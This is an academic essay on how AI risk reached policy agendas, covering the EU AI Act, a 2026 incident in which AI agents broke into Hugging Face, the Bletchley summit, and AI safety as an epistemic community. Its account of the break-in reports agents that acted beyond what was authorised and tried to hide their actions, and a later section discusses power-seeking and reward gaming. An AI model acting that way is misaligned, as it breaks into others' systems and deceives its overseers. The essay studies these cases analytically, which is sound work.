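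A disaster also shows that something has failed, and it usually comes with victims and somebody to blame, but ChatGPT's release had neither. Most people who tried it in its first weeks saw a useful or amusing tool, and those who worried mainly worried about cheating in schools, jobs or false information. Nothing in the product suggested extinction, so people had to make that argument. They did so in the open letter of March 2023, when Hinton left Google in May, and in the extinction statement at the end of that month. GPT-4, a much stronger model, also came out in March. Because all this happened within six months of ChatGPT's release, nobody can say how much of the attention to AI *risk* was due to the chatbot.

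ChatGPT was probably not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It is closer to the crises that DeLeo and colleagues added, which develop quickly and last a long time. Evidence accumulated quickly, with an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and continued to accumulate as companies released better models. The launch by itself raised attention to AI in general. Attention to AI risk rose because people who already cared about it took advantage of the launch. Birkland explains the difference between earthquakes and hurricanes in the same way.

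### The EU AI Act, before and after

The European Union's AI Act is the best case for studying ChatGPT's effect on a law, because legislators were already working on the bill when ChatGPT appeared. The record therefore shows what they had agreed beforehand.

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, so a program for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter almost none. General-purpose models had no obvious place in this scheme because they can do a wide range of tasks.

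Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recounts that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the draft Act's gap on general-purpose AI in a public consultation in August 2021. That November Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested that such AI might need its own treatment. France pressed the point in 2022. By late 2022 the member states had agreed that providers of such systems should carry some obligations. They adopted that position within days of ChatGPT's release, but they had been negotiating it for months, so ChatGPT can have had very little influence on it.

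The rules then became much more ambitious. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a draft with a separate, tiered set of duties for the models themselves. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe it as the first version to take full account of the new systems. Several member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's position that autumn, and general-purpose AI became one of the most contested subjects in the talks. Negotiators settled the issue on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session.

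Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers face lighter requirements. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Uuk's examples of systemic risk are large cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. People could support these rules about AI risk without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

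Uuk writes that ChatGPT did not reveal the gap but "made it politically impossible to ignore." Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped to shape these provisions, and so has an interest in showing that the early warnings were right, but the dates support the main point. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT surprised EU legislators. This is probably consistent with Uuk's account, because a few specialists and lobbyists had seen the problem while most legislators had not thought about it.

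Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have included something on general-purpose AI, but with weaker duties. This is a guess, because better models were coming anyway and one of them might have had the same effect a few months later. The sequence still resembles the one that led to the Oil Pollution Act, although ChatGPT's release left no physical damage to clean up. In both cases, a bill was already under discussion, a group had a specific complaint, and an event changed what was politically possible.

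### How officials reacted to the break-in

The earliest recorded reaction from Congress came on 3 August 2026, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, when the House cybersecurity committee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*, 2026).

The bigger response took another five weeks. On 10 September Senator Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that on the same day the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models.

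Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic two days earlier may explain the timing. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) quotes Hawley's letter, which mentioned the break-in alongside a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. A theft of data does not by itself suggest extinction, but the researchers supplied that connection and Hawley used it. This fits Birkland's finding that an event needs people ready to explain what it means.

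There are more mundane explanations for the delay, though. Congress is normally away for most of August, and OpenAI published its full report only on 26 August. Hawley gave that report as the reason for the investigation. With a single case, we cannot separate the effect of the resignation from the effects of the recess and the report's publication date.

The subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, describes a discussion in which the same incident supported quite different remedies:

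- Hawley wanted companies to be liable for what their systems do: "if you break it, you pay for it."
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing law might already apply, but urged strict liability (liability without proof of fault) where agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.
- Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted independent evaluations throughout a model's development and closer monitoring.
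- Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, wanted better information-sharing and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and added that many other companies' models would soon have comparable abilities. On this reading, the incident is mainly evidence about where the technology is going. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", which makes the incident mainly evidence about one company. The first reading leads towards shared safeguards and the second towards lawsuits. An advocacy group had sued OpenAI the day before the hearing, in a case that the company calls "completely without merit".

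The official response in Europe came from the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the requests on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

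By then the AI Office had more than 125 staff and could fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Its enforcement powers had only just begun, on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. They come from rules that Parliament strengthened after ChatGPT's release, so that event had helped to shape the law officials needed for the next one.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. One likely difficulty is that the Act excludes systems meant purely for research, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

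### Whether a warning shot will produce regulation

People who work on AI risk have long used "warning shot" for an incident serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. Many of them have expected such an incident to persuade governments when arguments could not. At the Senate hearing, Hobbhahn called the recent incidents warning shots and added, "Next time, we may not be so lucky."

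Disasters have sometimes changed policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill led to a law, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed aviation security around the world. But these are the cases people remember. DeLeo and colleagues note that many disasters prompt no serious mobilisation, and research on floods and similar events suggests that a single event usually does not open a policy window, and that experience tends to build up over several.

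One objection is that politicians can take a danger seriously and still decide against acting. Several senators at the hearing were in roughly that position. Gary Peters, a Democrat, described policymakers as "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States behind China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, replied that a government that tightly restricts the internet would hardly let rogue agents operate freely. That is a fair reply to the claim that China would tolerate agents out of control, but a weaker one to Ernst, since a government can tightly control its agents and still race to build better ones.

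Critics also worry that governments will learn the wrong lesson, as with the 11 COVID-19 laws, which treated the damage and left the causes alone. After the break-in, the easy response is to isolate tests better and help companies patch their systems faster. Both are worth doing, but the incident alarmed researchers because the agents pursued a goal by means nobody had approved and then tried to hide some of what they had done, and neither measure addresses that. Defenders of the warning-shot idea can answer that this is a reason to prepare. Earthquake engineers got more than relief money because they arrived with proposals. If people concerned about loss of control have draft laws ready, the response could go beyond cybersecurity.

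The objection about time is harder to answer. After an oil spill or earthquake, a country can learn from the disaster before the next one, which will not be vastly larger. With AI, the next disaster might come too soon or be far larger. Hobbhahn told senators that leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. If so, an incident bad enough to get a law passed might come only when systems were nearly capable of causing a catastrophe. How much weight this objection deserves depends mostly on how fast one expects AI to improve, which policy process theory does not address.

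An incident also has to become known before it can serve as a warning. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never disclose many of these incidents. A tanker aground on a reef is hard to hide, but a company can be the only witness to what its models do in testing. The EU's reporting duty is meant to address this, but it has had early problems. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported a related incident to the AI Office, though the Office knew of it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before the duty applies.

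By early December 2026 the break-in had led to an investigation, a hearing and the EU's requests for information, but Congress had passed none of the three bills before it. Calling that a failure would be premature, because fewer than five months have passed since July. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months to pass after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, even though Congress had bills to consider from the start and oil covered the coastline.

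## Multiple streams: how Britain came to host a summit on AI safety in 2023

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a plan for regulating AI lightly. Ten weeks later it announced that it would host the first international summit on AI safety. No disaster happened in between, and the same party, prime minister and department were in charge throughout. ChatGPT had been available for four months when the plan came out, so its release alone cannot explain the change. Kingdon's multiple streams model suits this case because he designed it to explain timing, and because it treats the rise of a problem and the choice of a solution as separate questions.

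### How the model works

Kingdon drew on the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who in 1972 described organisations as containing "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted by Brookings). Kingdon thought government often worked the same way. Specialists develop a proposal for their own reasons, keep it ready and wait for a problem it might solve. Officials don't usually start with a problem, list the options and pick the best one.

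The problem stream contains the conditions that people want the government to do something about. Officials learn of them from indicators such as the unemployment rate, from focusing events, and from feedback on existing programmes. An indicator attracts attention mostly when it changes. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, note that 10% unemployment is hardly news in a country where the rate is always 10%, but a jump from 6% to 10% is.

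Even then, somebody has to interpret the change. In *Travelling Far and Wide?*, Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) point out that people could see COVID-19 as a matter of public health, civil rights, economic policy or globalisation, and that more data does not settle which view to take. They borrow the term "problem broker" from the political scientist Åsa Knaggård to describe someone who persuades officials that a condition is a problem, but who need not have a solution to offer.

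Solutions come from the policy stream. Officials, academics, think tanks and lobbyists in a field circulate ideas, criticise them and combine them, often for years before any minister takes an interest. Kingdon compared this to the primeval soup in which life evolved. Most ideas die there, and the survivors tend to meet a few criteria:

- Technical feasibility: the proposal would work if the government tried it.
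- Acceptable values: specialists in the field can support its aims and likely effects.
- Tolerable cost: the government can afford it.
- Likely acceptance: the public and elected politicians have a reasonable chance of agreeing to it.

Drafting a proposal takes much longer than the news takes to change, so a proposal that isn't ready when politicians become interested is usually too late. Cairney and Zahariadis add that politicians may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know that a solution already exists.

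The political stream consists of the government and parliament, the parties, interest groups, and what Kingdon called the national mood. This means what politicians believe the public thinks, which may differ from what polls show. Kingdon was writing about the United States, where the president and Congress often block each other. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg write in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that in parliamentary systems, parties matter more than interest groups or the national mood. A British government with a majority controls both the ministries and the House of Commons, so the political stream depends largely on what the prime minister and the governing party will support.

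Herweg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of policy window. A problem window opens when a crisis or a worsening indicator makes officials want to act, and an advocate then has to show that a favourite proposal would solve that problem. A political window opens when the government changes or politicians sense a shift in the national mood. If a new government already likes the advocate's proposal, the advocate has to find a problem that justifies it.

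Coupling is the work of joining the streams while a window is open. Kingdon thought one could nearly always name the person, or the few people, who had done it. Later scholars divide the work between the policy entrepreneur, who promotes the proposal, and a "political entrepreneur", an elected leader such as a minister who takes it up and gathers support. If they succeed, the proposal reaches the decision agenda. (Some scholars treat the bargaining needed to pass it as a second window, with its own round of coupling.)

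### From the white paper to Bletchley

The March plan was a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It left existing regulators to supervise the uses of AI in their own fields and set no rules for the companies developing the models. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 history of British AI policy, dates the first British concern about catastrophic risk to around 2012, when the London company DeepMind was beginning to produce impressive work. Regulatory discussion at the time was about bias and discrimination. According to *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary that a researcher posted on a forum that autumn, existential risk came up once in the white paper, as an example of the unlikely but severe dangers that risk assessors should not ignore.

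On 13 April the *Financial Times* published a long essay by Ian Hogarth, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups and co-wrote an annual review of the field, so readers could not easily dismiss the essay as hostility to technology. It described a few companies racing to build systems they did not know how to control, with very little public oversight. Hogarth raised the idea of banning the most ambitious research everywhere except in a secure, isolated facility.

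Less than two weeks later the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave it the job of accelerating the country's capability in the technology. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) described the purpose as sovereignty and competitiveness, with benefits for public services and the economy, although the title of the government's announcement also referred to "safe AI". Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, a small team with money and the freedom to act quickly. There is no sign that Hogarth's essay influenced the announcement, which officials must have been preparing for some time.

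Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". It also praised AI's potential to transform humanity for the better and defended the white paper's approach. Six days later, all three heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

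Britain announced the summit on 7 June, while Sunak was visiting Washington, and named Hogarth chair of the taskforce on 18 June. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes the same £100 million differently, as money for both seizing AI's opportunities and making the systems safer and more reliable.

The taskforce started with one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Its first report, in September, named an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had signed both of that spring's public warnings, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on the control of advanced AI. Its partners included ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had led the prime minister's domestic private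 office.

In October the organisers published a programme with eight round tables on the first day, one of them about loss of control. Their description of the summit's scope covered misuse and loss of control but did not mention existential risk. The *Update* said this was a shame. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute complained of the opposite, that the summit was "primarily concerned with existential risks". They probably disagreed partly about words, since "loss of control" could mean anything from a costly accident to the end of humanity.

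Sunak did mention extinction in a speech on 26 October. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, Gill (2023) reports that Sunak began with the opportunities and then listed biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and a superintelligence that could wipe out humanity. He presented the last as a possibility that did not yet justify alarm. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate new models, proposed an international panel of experts like the one on climate change, and promised £2.5 billion for computing power.

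The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the EU. It warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but did not mention extinction. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the summit's summary described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and that delegates resolved to define decisions that people should never hand over to AI. In a speech at the American embassy on the first day, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked whether it was not existential for an old person to lose a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. Most of the civil society groups in London were not invited to Bletchley and met at the British Library.

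### What filled the streams

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) gives the most direct scholarly account of what changed in the problem stream. Cheung, who focuses on the role of ideas in policy, finds that the new models of late 2022 and early 2023 set off widespread concern about existential threats, and that Britain changed its approach in response. In explaining this change, Cheung stresses the perception of a crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to the public interest of humanity as a whole. Cheung also suggests that the ability to set the agenda for digital policy is becoming a distinct kind of power, which could either reduce or worsen the technology's effects.

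The government's announcements mostly support this. AI models improved little between late March and early June, but the official description of them changed considerably. In between, several people acted as problem brokers, including Hogarth, Hinton and the company heads who met Sunak.

The government, though, seems to have kept its frame of opportunity when it added one of threat, and to have treated safety partly as another field in which Britain could lead. The £2.5 billion for computing power was 25 times the taskforce's initial budget. Gill quotes a government discussion paper, published the day before Sunak's speech, in which "the overarching risk" was that people would lose trust in AI and so miss out on its benefits. Someone who took extinction seriously would probably not have ranked the risks that way.

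Ideas were already available in the policy stream. By testing GPT-4 before its release, ARC Evals had shown that outsiders could examine a company's model for dangerous abilities. The Vaccine Taskforce provided an administrative template. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offered policymakers a framework that sorted risks by whether they arise in design and training, soon after release, or as a system spreads through society. Sam Altman recommended licensing to the US Senate in May, and in June Lucy Powell, then Labour's spokesperson on digital policy, suggested licensing AI developers the way governments license medicines and nuclear power.

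In the political stream, Sunak was enthusiastic about technology, had a parliamentary majority and faced almost no organised opposition to a summit. The companies that a summit might have threatened were willing to attend. There was also an international gap to fill. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* groups the summit with the G7's Hiroshima process and the reports of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, as the first international initiatives on generative AI. CSIS reports that British officials argued that the existing forums either concentrated on other aspects of AI or included only advanced economies. The Bletchley summit included China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and several other countries that belonged to none of these forums.

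### Who joined them

Sunak fits the role of political entrepreneur well. No other elected politician did as much to bring the summit about, and announcing it five months ahead gave officials a deadline. Cairney and Zahariadis mention deadlines as a way of limiting conflict when many issues compete for a window. The deadline also meant the government needed something to announce by November, which must have helped the proposal for an institute.

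As a policy entrepreneur, Hogarth is more likely to have joined the problem to the AI Safety Institute than to the summit. Hogarth ran the taskforce that later became the institute, but Britain announced the summit 11 days before it announced Hogarth's appointment. The essay may have influenced people in Downing Street, and Hogarth may have spoken to them privately, but neither is established in the public record.

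Herweg and colleagues describe a form of coupling called "commissioning", in which a leader selects a solution and, with it, the entrepreneur who will promote it. They discuss commissioning in autocracies, where one leader dominates the political stream, but it may also fit a British prime minister with a majority. In Kingdon's account, the entrepreneur usually persuades a politician to adopt an idea, but in June 2023 Sunak already wanted to act on AI safety and picked a well-known advocate to lead the work.

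The case also casts doubt on the assumption that the streams flow separately. The heads of the AI companies warned ministers about the danger, helped to work out the voluntary measures against it, and led the industry that stricter measures would have constrained. CSIS reports that many civil society groups saw the summit's narrow scope as powerful companies co-opting AI safety. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) raises a related worry and argues that governments should say what they mean by "the public" before they regulate in its name.

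Scholars who use the model reply that separate streams are a conceptual device and that real ones may overlap. That is reasonable, but if the same few people were active in all three streams, treating the streams as independent until they happened to meet makes the outcome look more accidental than it was.

### Why an institute and not a licence

Licensing would have required a developer to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. The institute could only test models that companies chose to share. Both proposals addressed the same problem, and both were available in 2023, so Kingdon's survival criteria ought to help explain why one succeeded. The table applies them to the British choice, and its verdicts do not come from a published study.

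| Criterion | Testing institute | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Moderate: tests existed, though they were immature | Low: it needed reliable tests and an agreed pass mark |
| Acceptable values | High: both enthusiasts and worried researchers wanted more information | Disputed: it cut against the "pro-innovation" white paper |
| Tolerable cost | High: the taskforce already had £100 million | Uncertain: it needed a regulator, and developers would bear costs too |
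| Likely acceptance | High: the leading companies had agreed to cooperate | Mixed: Labour was interested, but Sunak did not want to legislate yet |

Feasibility probably mattered a great deal. Licensing requires a test that applicants can fail, and in 2023 nobody could say with confidence which results should keep a model off the market. Sunak argued in the October speech that governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. An institute could start work before anyone had decided which results should rule a model out, and its findings might later make licensing workable.

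Cairney and Zahariadis also note that a proposal is more appealing if it works under current law than if it needs major legislation. The government could turn the taskforce into an institute by administrative decision, whereas licensing would have needed an act of Parliament, and an election was due by January 2025.

Comparison with the EU suggests that this legal difference mattered more than the state of the science. European negotiators had the same immature tests and still agreed on binding duties. But they already had a bill, and adding a chapter to a bill is much easier than starting one. Britain's white paper was seven months old when the summit met, and binding rules would have meant abandoning much of it.

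Uncertainty about AI may also have favoured testing. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argues that the dynamics of multiple streams may vary with the kind of uncertainty decision-makers face. A government that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is can reasonably start by funding research to find out. Such research could narrow the uncertainty about what models can do, but it would do much less to settle whether AI is mainly an industry to promote or a hazard to contain.

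People who wanted stricter rules could reply that a government can always ask for more information, and that the dangerous models may already exist by the time the evidence is conclusive. Gill was more sympathetic and thought Sunak was right to establish the facts before choosing a solution, but also thought that Sunak's optimism still had to be reconciled with the talk of extreme risks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records that Britain founded an institute and hosted a summit but, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of frontier models.

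Hogarth's own position shows how much a proposal may have to change to become policy. His April essay considered a ban on most work towards "God-like" AI. By November he was chairing a body that had no power to prohibit anything. This can be read as a retreat, or as what Kingdon called softening up, the slow process by which advocates trim an idea until others can accept it. Hogarth may also have thought that a working institute was more useful than a ban that was never adopted.

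### Whether anyone can recognise a window in advance

The most common criticism of multiple streams is that its users identify windows only afterwards, judging whether one was open by whether anything changed. Cairney and Zahariadis report that the political scientist Paul Sabatier and others complained that windows "seem to appear as *deus ex machina*", like a god lowered onto the stage to rescue a play's plot.

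Loose use of the model has made this worse. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard handbook chapters on the model. Only 334, about a tenth, stated in the abstract that they applied the model. An earlier review had found that researchers used the same terms without agreeing on their definitions.

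Researchers have responded by writing down hypotheses that could turn out to be false. The main one, from Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, is that an agenda is more likely to change if a window opens, the streams are ready, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Cairney and Zahariadis propose others about the parts of the model. For example, they expect persistent entrepreneurs with access to power to succeed more often, and politicians to prefer proposals that powerful interest groups don't strongly oppose.

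These hypotheses are only useful if researchers also look at cases where nothing happened, such as the open letter of March 2023. The letter attracted enormous publicity and called on governments to impose a pause if the companies would not agree to one. Britain published its white paper a week later without changing course, and no government imposed a pause. The model explains this fairly well, since a pause did badly on almost every survival criterion, whereas the summit and the institute did well. But the explanation has the same weakness as the one for licensing. "Acceptable values" and "likely acceptance" are hard to measure separately from the decision, and a scholar who knows what a government chose will be tempted to score that option highly.

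A hypothesis about elections is easier to test because doing so doesn't require judging the proposal. Herweg and colleagues argue that a government is very likely to act on a problem that seems to threaten its re-election, and that this opens a problem window. If that happened in Britain, there should be signs that Sunak or the Conservative Party feared losing votes over AI.

The evidence is against this hypothesis. Gill, writing a week before the summit, judged that it was "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner". The explanations Gill considered were that Sunak wanted a legacy, welcomed a distraction from problems at home, and sincerely thought the subject mattered. This is one informed commentator's view, and interviews or memoirs would be better evidence of what Sunak believed. Arguing that hosting world leaders makes any prime minister look more electable would make the hypothesis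 impossible to disprove, because nearly everything a prime minister does in public could then count as electioneering.

So an electoral threat probably does not explain the British window. This doesn't refute the hypothesis that such a threat makes action likely, since governments can also act for other reasons. A change of government doesn't explain the window either, because Sunak had been in office since October 2022 and had approved the white paper. The remaining possibilities are a problem window without an electoral threat and a political window that opened because ministers sensed a shift in the national mood. The spring's headlines are evidence for both, and the model provides no clear way to choose between them.

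The absence of electoral pressure made Britain's policy easier to reverse. A policy that rests on one prime minister's interest is much easier to drop than one that voters demand, because the next government faces the same voters. Britain did later change course, in what Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls a sharp turn.

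## Epistemic communities: experts as the source of the alarm

Rishi Sunak and most of the officials around him could not check for themselves whether AI might one day escape human control, so they had to decide whom to believe. In multiple streams theory, experts mostly stay in the background and refine proposals until a politician needs one. Peter Haas gave experts a larger role, arguing that they can change what a government thinks the problem is, and sometimes what it thinks its own interests are.

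### Haas's four criteria

The standard definition comes from Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject. Members of an epistemic community may come from different disciplines, but they have an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need, and they share four things:

- Values: a principled reason for wanting to act.
- Causal beliefs: an account of what produces the problem, and therefore of which policies would help.
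- Standards of evidence: their own agreed ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.
- A policy goal: a set of problems to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off.

Haas counted economists and engineers, as well as natural scientists, as members of epistemic communities. But Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research was limited to groups of scientists and to single cases.

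Haas separates these communities from other groups mainly by their beliefs:

| | Members share causal beliefs | Members do not share causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Members share values** | Epistemic community | Interest group or social movement |
| **Members do not share values** | Discipline or profession | Legislators and government agencies |

Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, but Keynesian economists could be an epistemic community. Haas adds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the disputes over whaling, the scientists who studied whales formed an epistemic community, while the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners belonged to interest groups.

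The mechanism has three steps, which Haas calls uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. First, officials face a problem they do not understand. They may not realise this until a crisis, though experts can also cause the shock when their findings reach the news. Politicians in this position cannot easily tell which policy would help them keep power, so they have less reason than usual to ignore advice. Experts then explain what causes what and rule out some options. Finally, members of the community take posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem can outlast the crisis.

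In Haas's account, some politicians consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to share the blame if it goes wrong. But experts whom a leader invites for political reasons sometimes move policy further than the leader intended.

The theory explains experts' influence, and Haas states explicitly that it does not address whether their advice is correct. So even if AI safety researchers are an epistemic community, that is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

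### The arms controllers

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for AI because its experts also advised on a catastrophe that had never happened. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations of how one might start came from theories and abstract models, as Adler (1992) explains in *The emergence of cooperation*.

The American community took shape in the 1950s. At the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, Albert Wohlstetter studied how vulnerable American bombers and missiles were to surprise attack. Economists such as Thomas Schelling brought in game theory, and physicists joined from the weapons laboratories of the Second World War. Jerome Wiesner, who ran the staff of a government study of defence against nuclear attack, became convinced that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life. After Sputnik, President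 Eisenhower created a science advisory committee in the White House, and Wiesner was one of its first members.

The community's main idea was that two enemies could remain enemies and still agree on limits that made a first strike less tempting. Surprisingly, this meant that defences could be dangerous, because a country that could shoot down incoming missiles might feel safe enough to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The American government based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on these ideas, and they gradually spread there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences on both sides.

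The arms controllers did not speak for everyone who studied nuclear weapons. Other strategists thought a nuclear war could be fought and won, while peace campaigners wanted to abolish the weapons. The arms control community consisted of several factions that shared some common ground against these rivals, and some of its scientists preferred disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure. Adler uses the case to ask how much coherence an epistemic community needs, and it seems to need less than the word "community" suggests.

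### How AI safety became a field

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton applied the idea of an epistemic community to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. These activities both produced the field's knowledge and recruited its members. A student could read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, get career advice from an organisation in the same network, and end up working at an AI company and writing for one of the field's forums. According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so they will keep influencing the debate.

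Campos and Schiff trace the history and funding of work on extreme AI risk in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI that could match people at any task. By 2005 its staff had concluded that such a system might kill everyone, and they turned to preventing that. They and researchers at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford wrote most of the early influential work, although only a minority of either group had a background in technical AI research.

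From the start, the people who warned about AI were close to the people building it. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. From about 2015, a less pessimistic group gained influence. It included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who each led safety work at OpenAI before Amodei left to start Anthropic and Christiano left to start a research nonprofit.

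Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy then became the main funder of work on AI risk. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. By 2023 the foundation had granted $330 million, which paid for university research, fellowships, conferences and training. Another large fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, started in 2022 and collapsed with his company the same year.

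Philanthropists paid for an AI safety network years before many governments wanted one. This differs from Haas's sequence, in which expert networks grow as officials start to demand their advice. The early funding helps to explain how quickly Britain could staff its taskforce in 2023.

Some members also knew the literature on expert influence. A link post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* for its account of a community "in many ways similar to the EA community". This makes the theory harder to test, because a group that has read about epistemic communities may set out to look like one.

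### Whether AI safety researchers qualify

Of Haas's criteria for an epistemic community, AI safety researchers best meet the one on shared values. They agree that preventing human extinction deserves a great deal of effort even if extinction is unlikely, and many give heavy weight to future generations. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, so these researchers are more distinctive in their willingness to act on a small or uncertain probability of it.

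Their causal beliefs are more open to dispute. A central one is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so that AI systems with many different goals would all tend to seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many agents would therefore pursue power.
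3. They would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future.

Only the third claim supports a forecast of catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, for example, but Thorstad also cares about other people and the law, and so doesn't rob banks. Defenders of the third claim point to training failures, such as a simulated agent that learned to put a bucket over its head because its reward depended on seeing few dry tomato plants. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but thinks they are far from enough to support the argument, especially since language models understand ordinary morality quite well. When asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for research.

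A polite refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do as an agent on a long task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 presumably ran on models that could have explained why breaking into other people's computers is wrong. But a break-in falls far short of taking permanent control of humanity, so Thorstad's objection still counts against the third claim.

AI safety probably fits the definition least well on standards of evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. Much of their work appeared on forums without formal peer review. Campos and Schiff add that extinction can happen only once, so the field gets very little feedback on whether its methods work. In the field's defence, Haas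 requires only that members share standards, and nuclear strategists could not run a decisive test of their theories either. Tests for dangerous abilities have also spread since 2023, giving safety researchers results that outsiders can examine.

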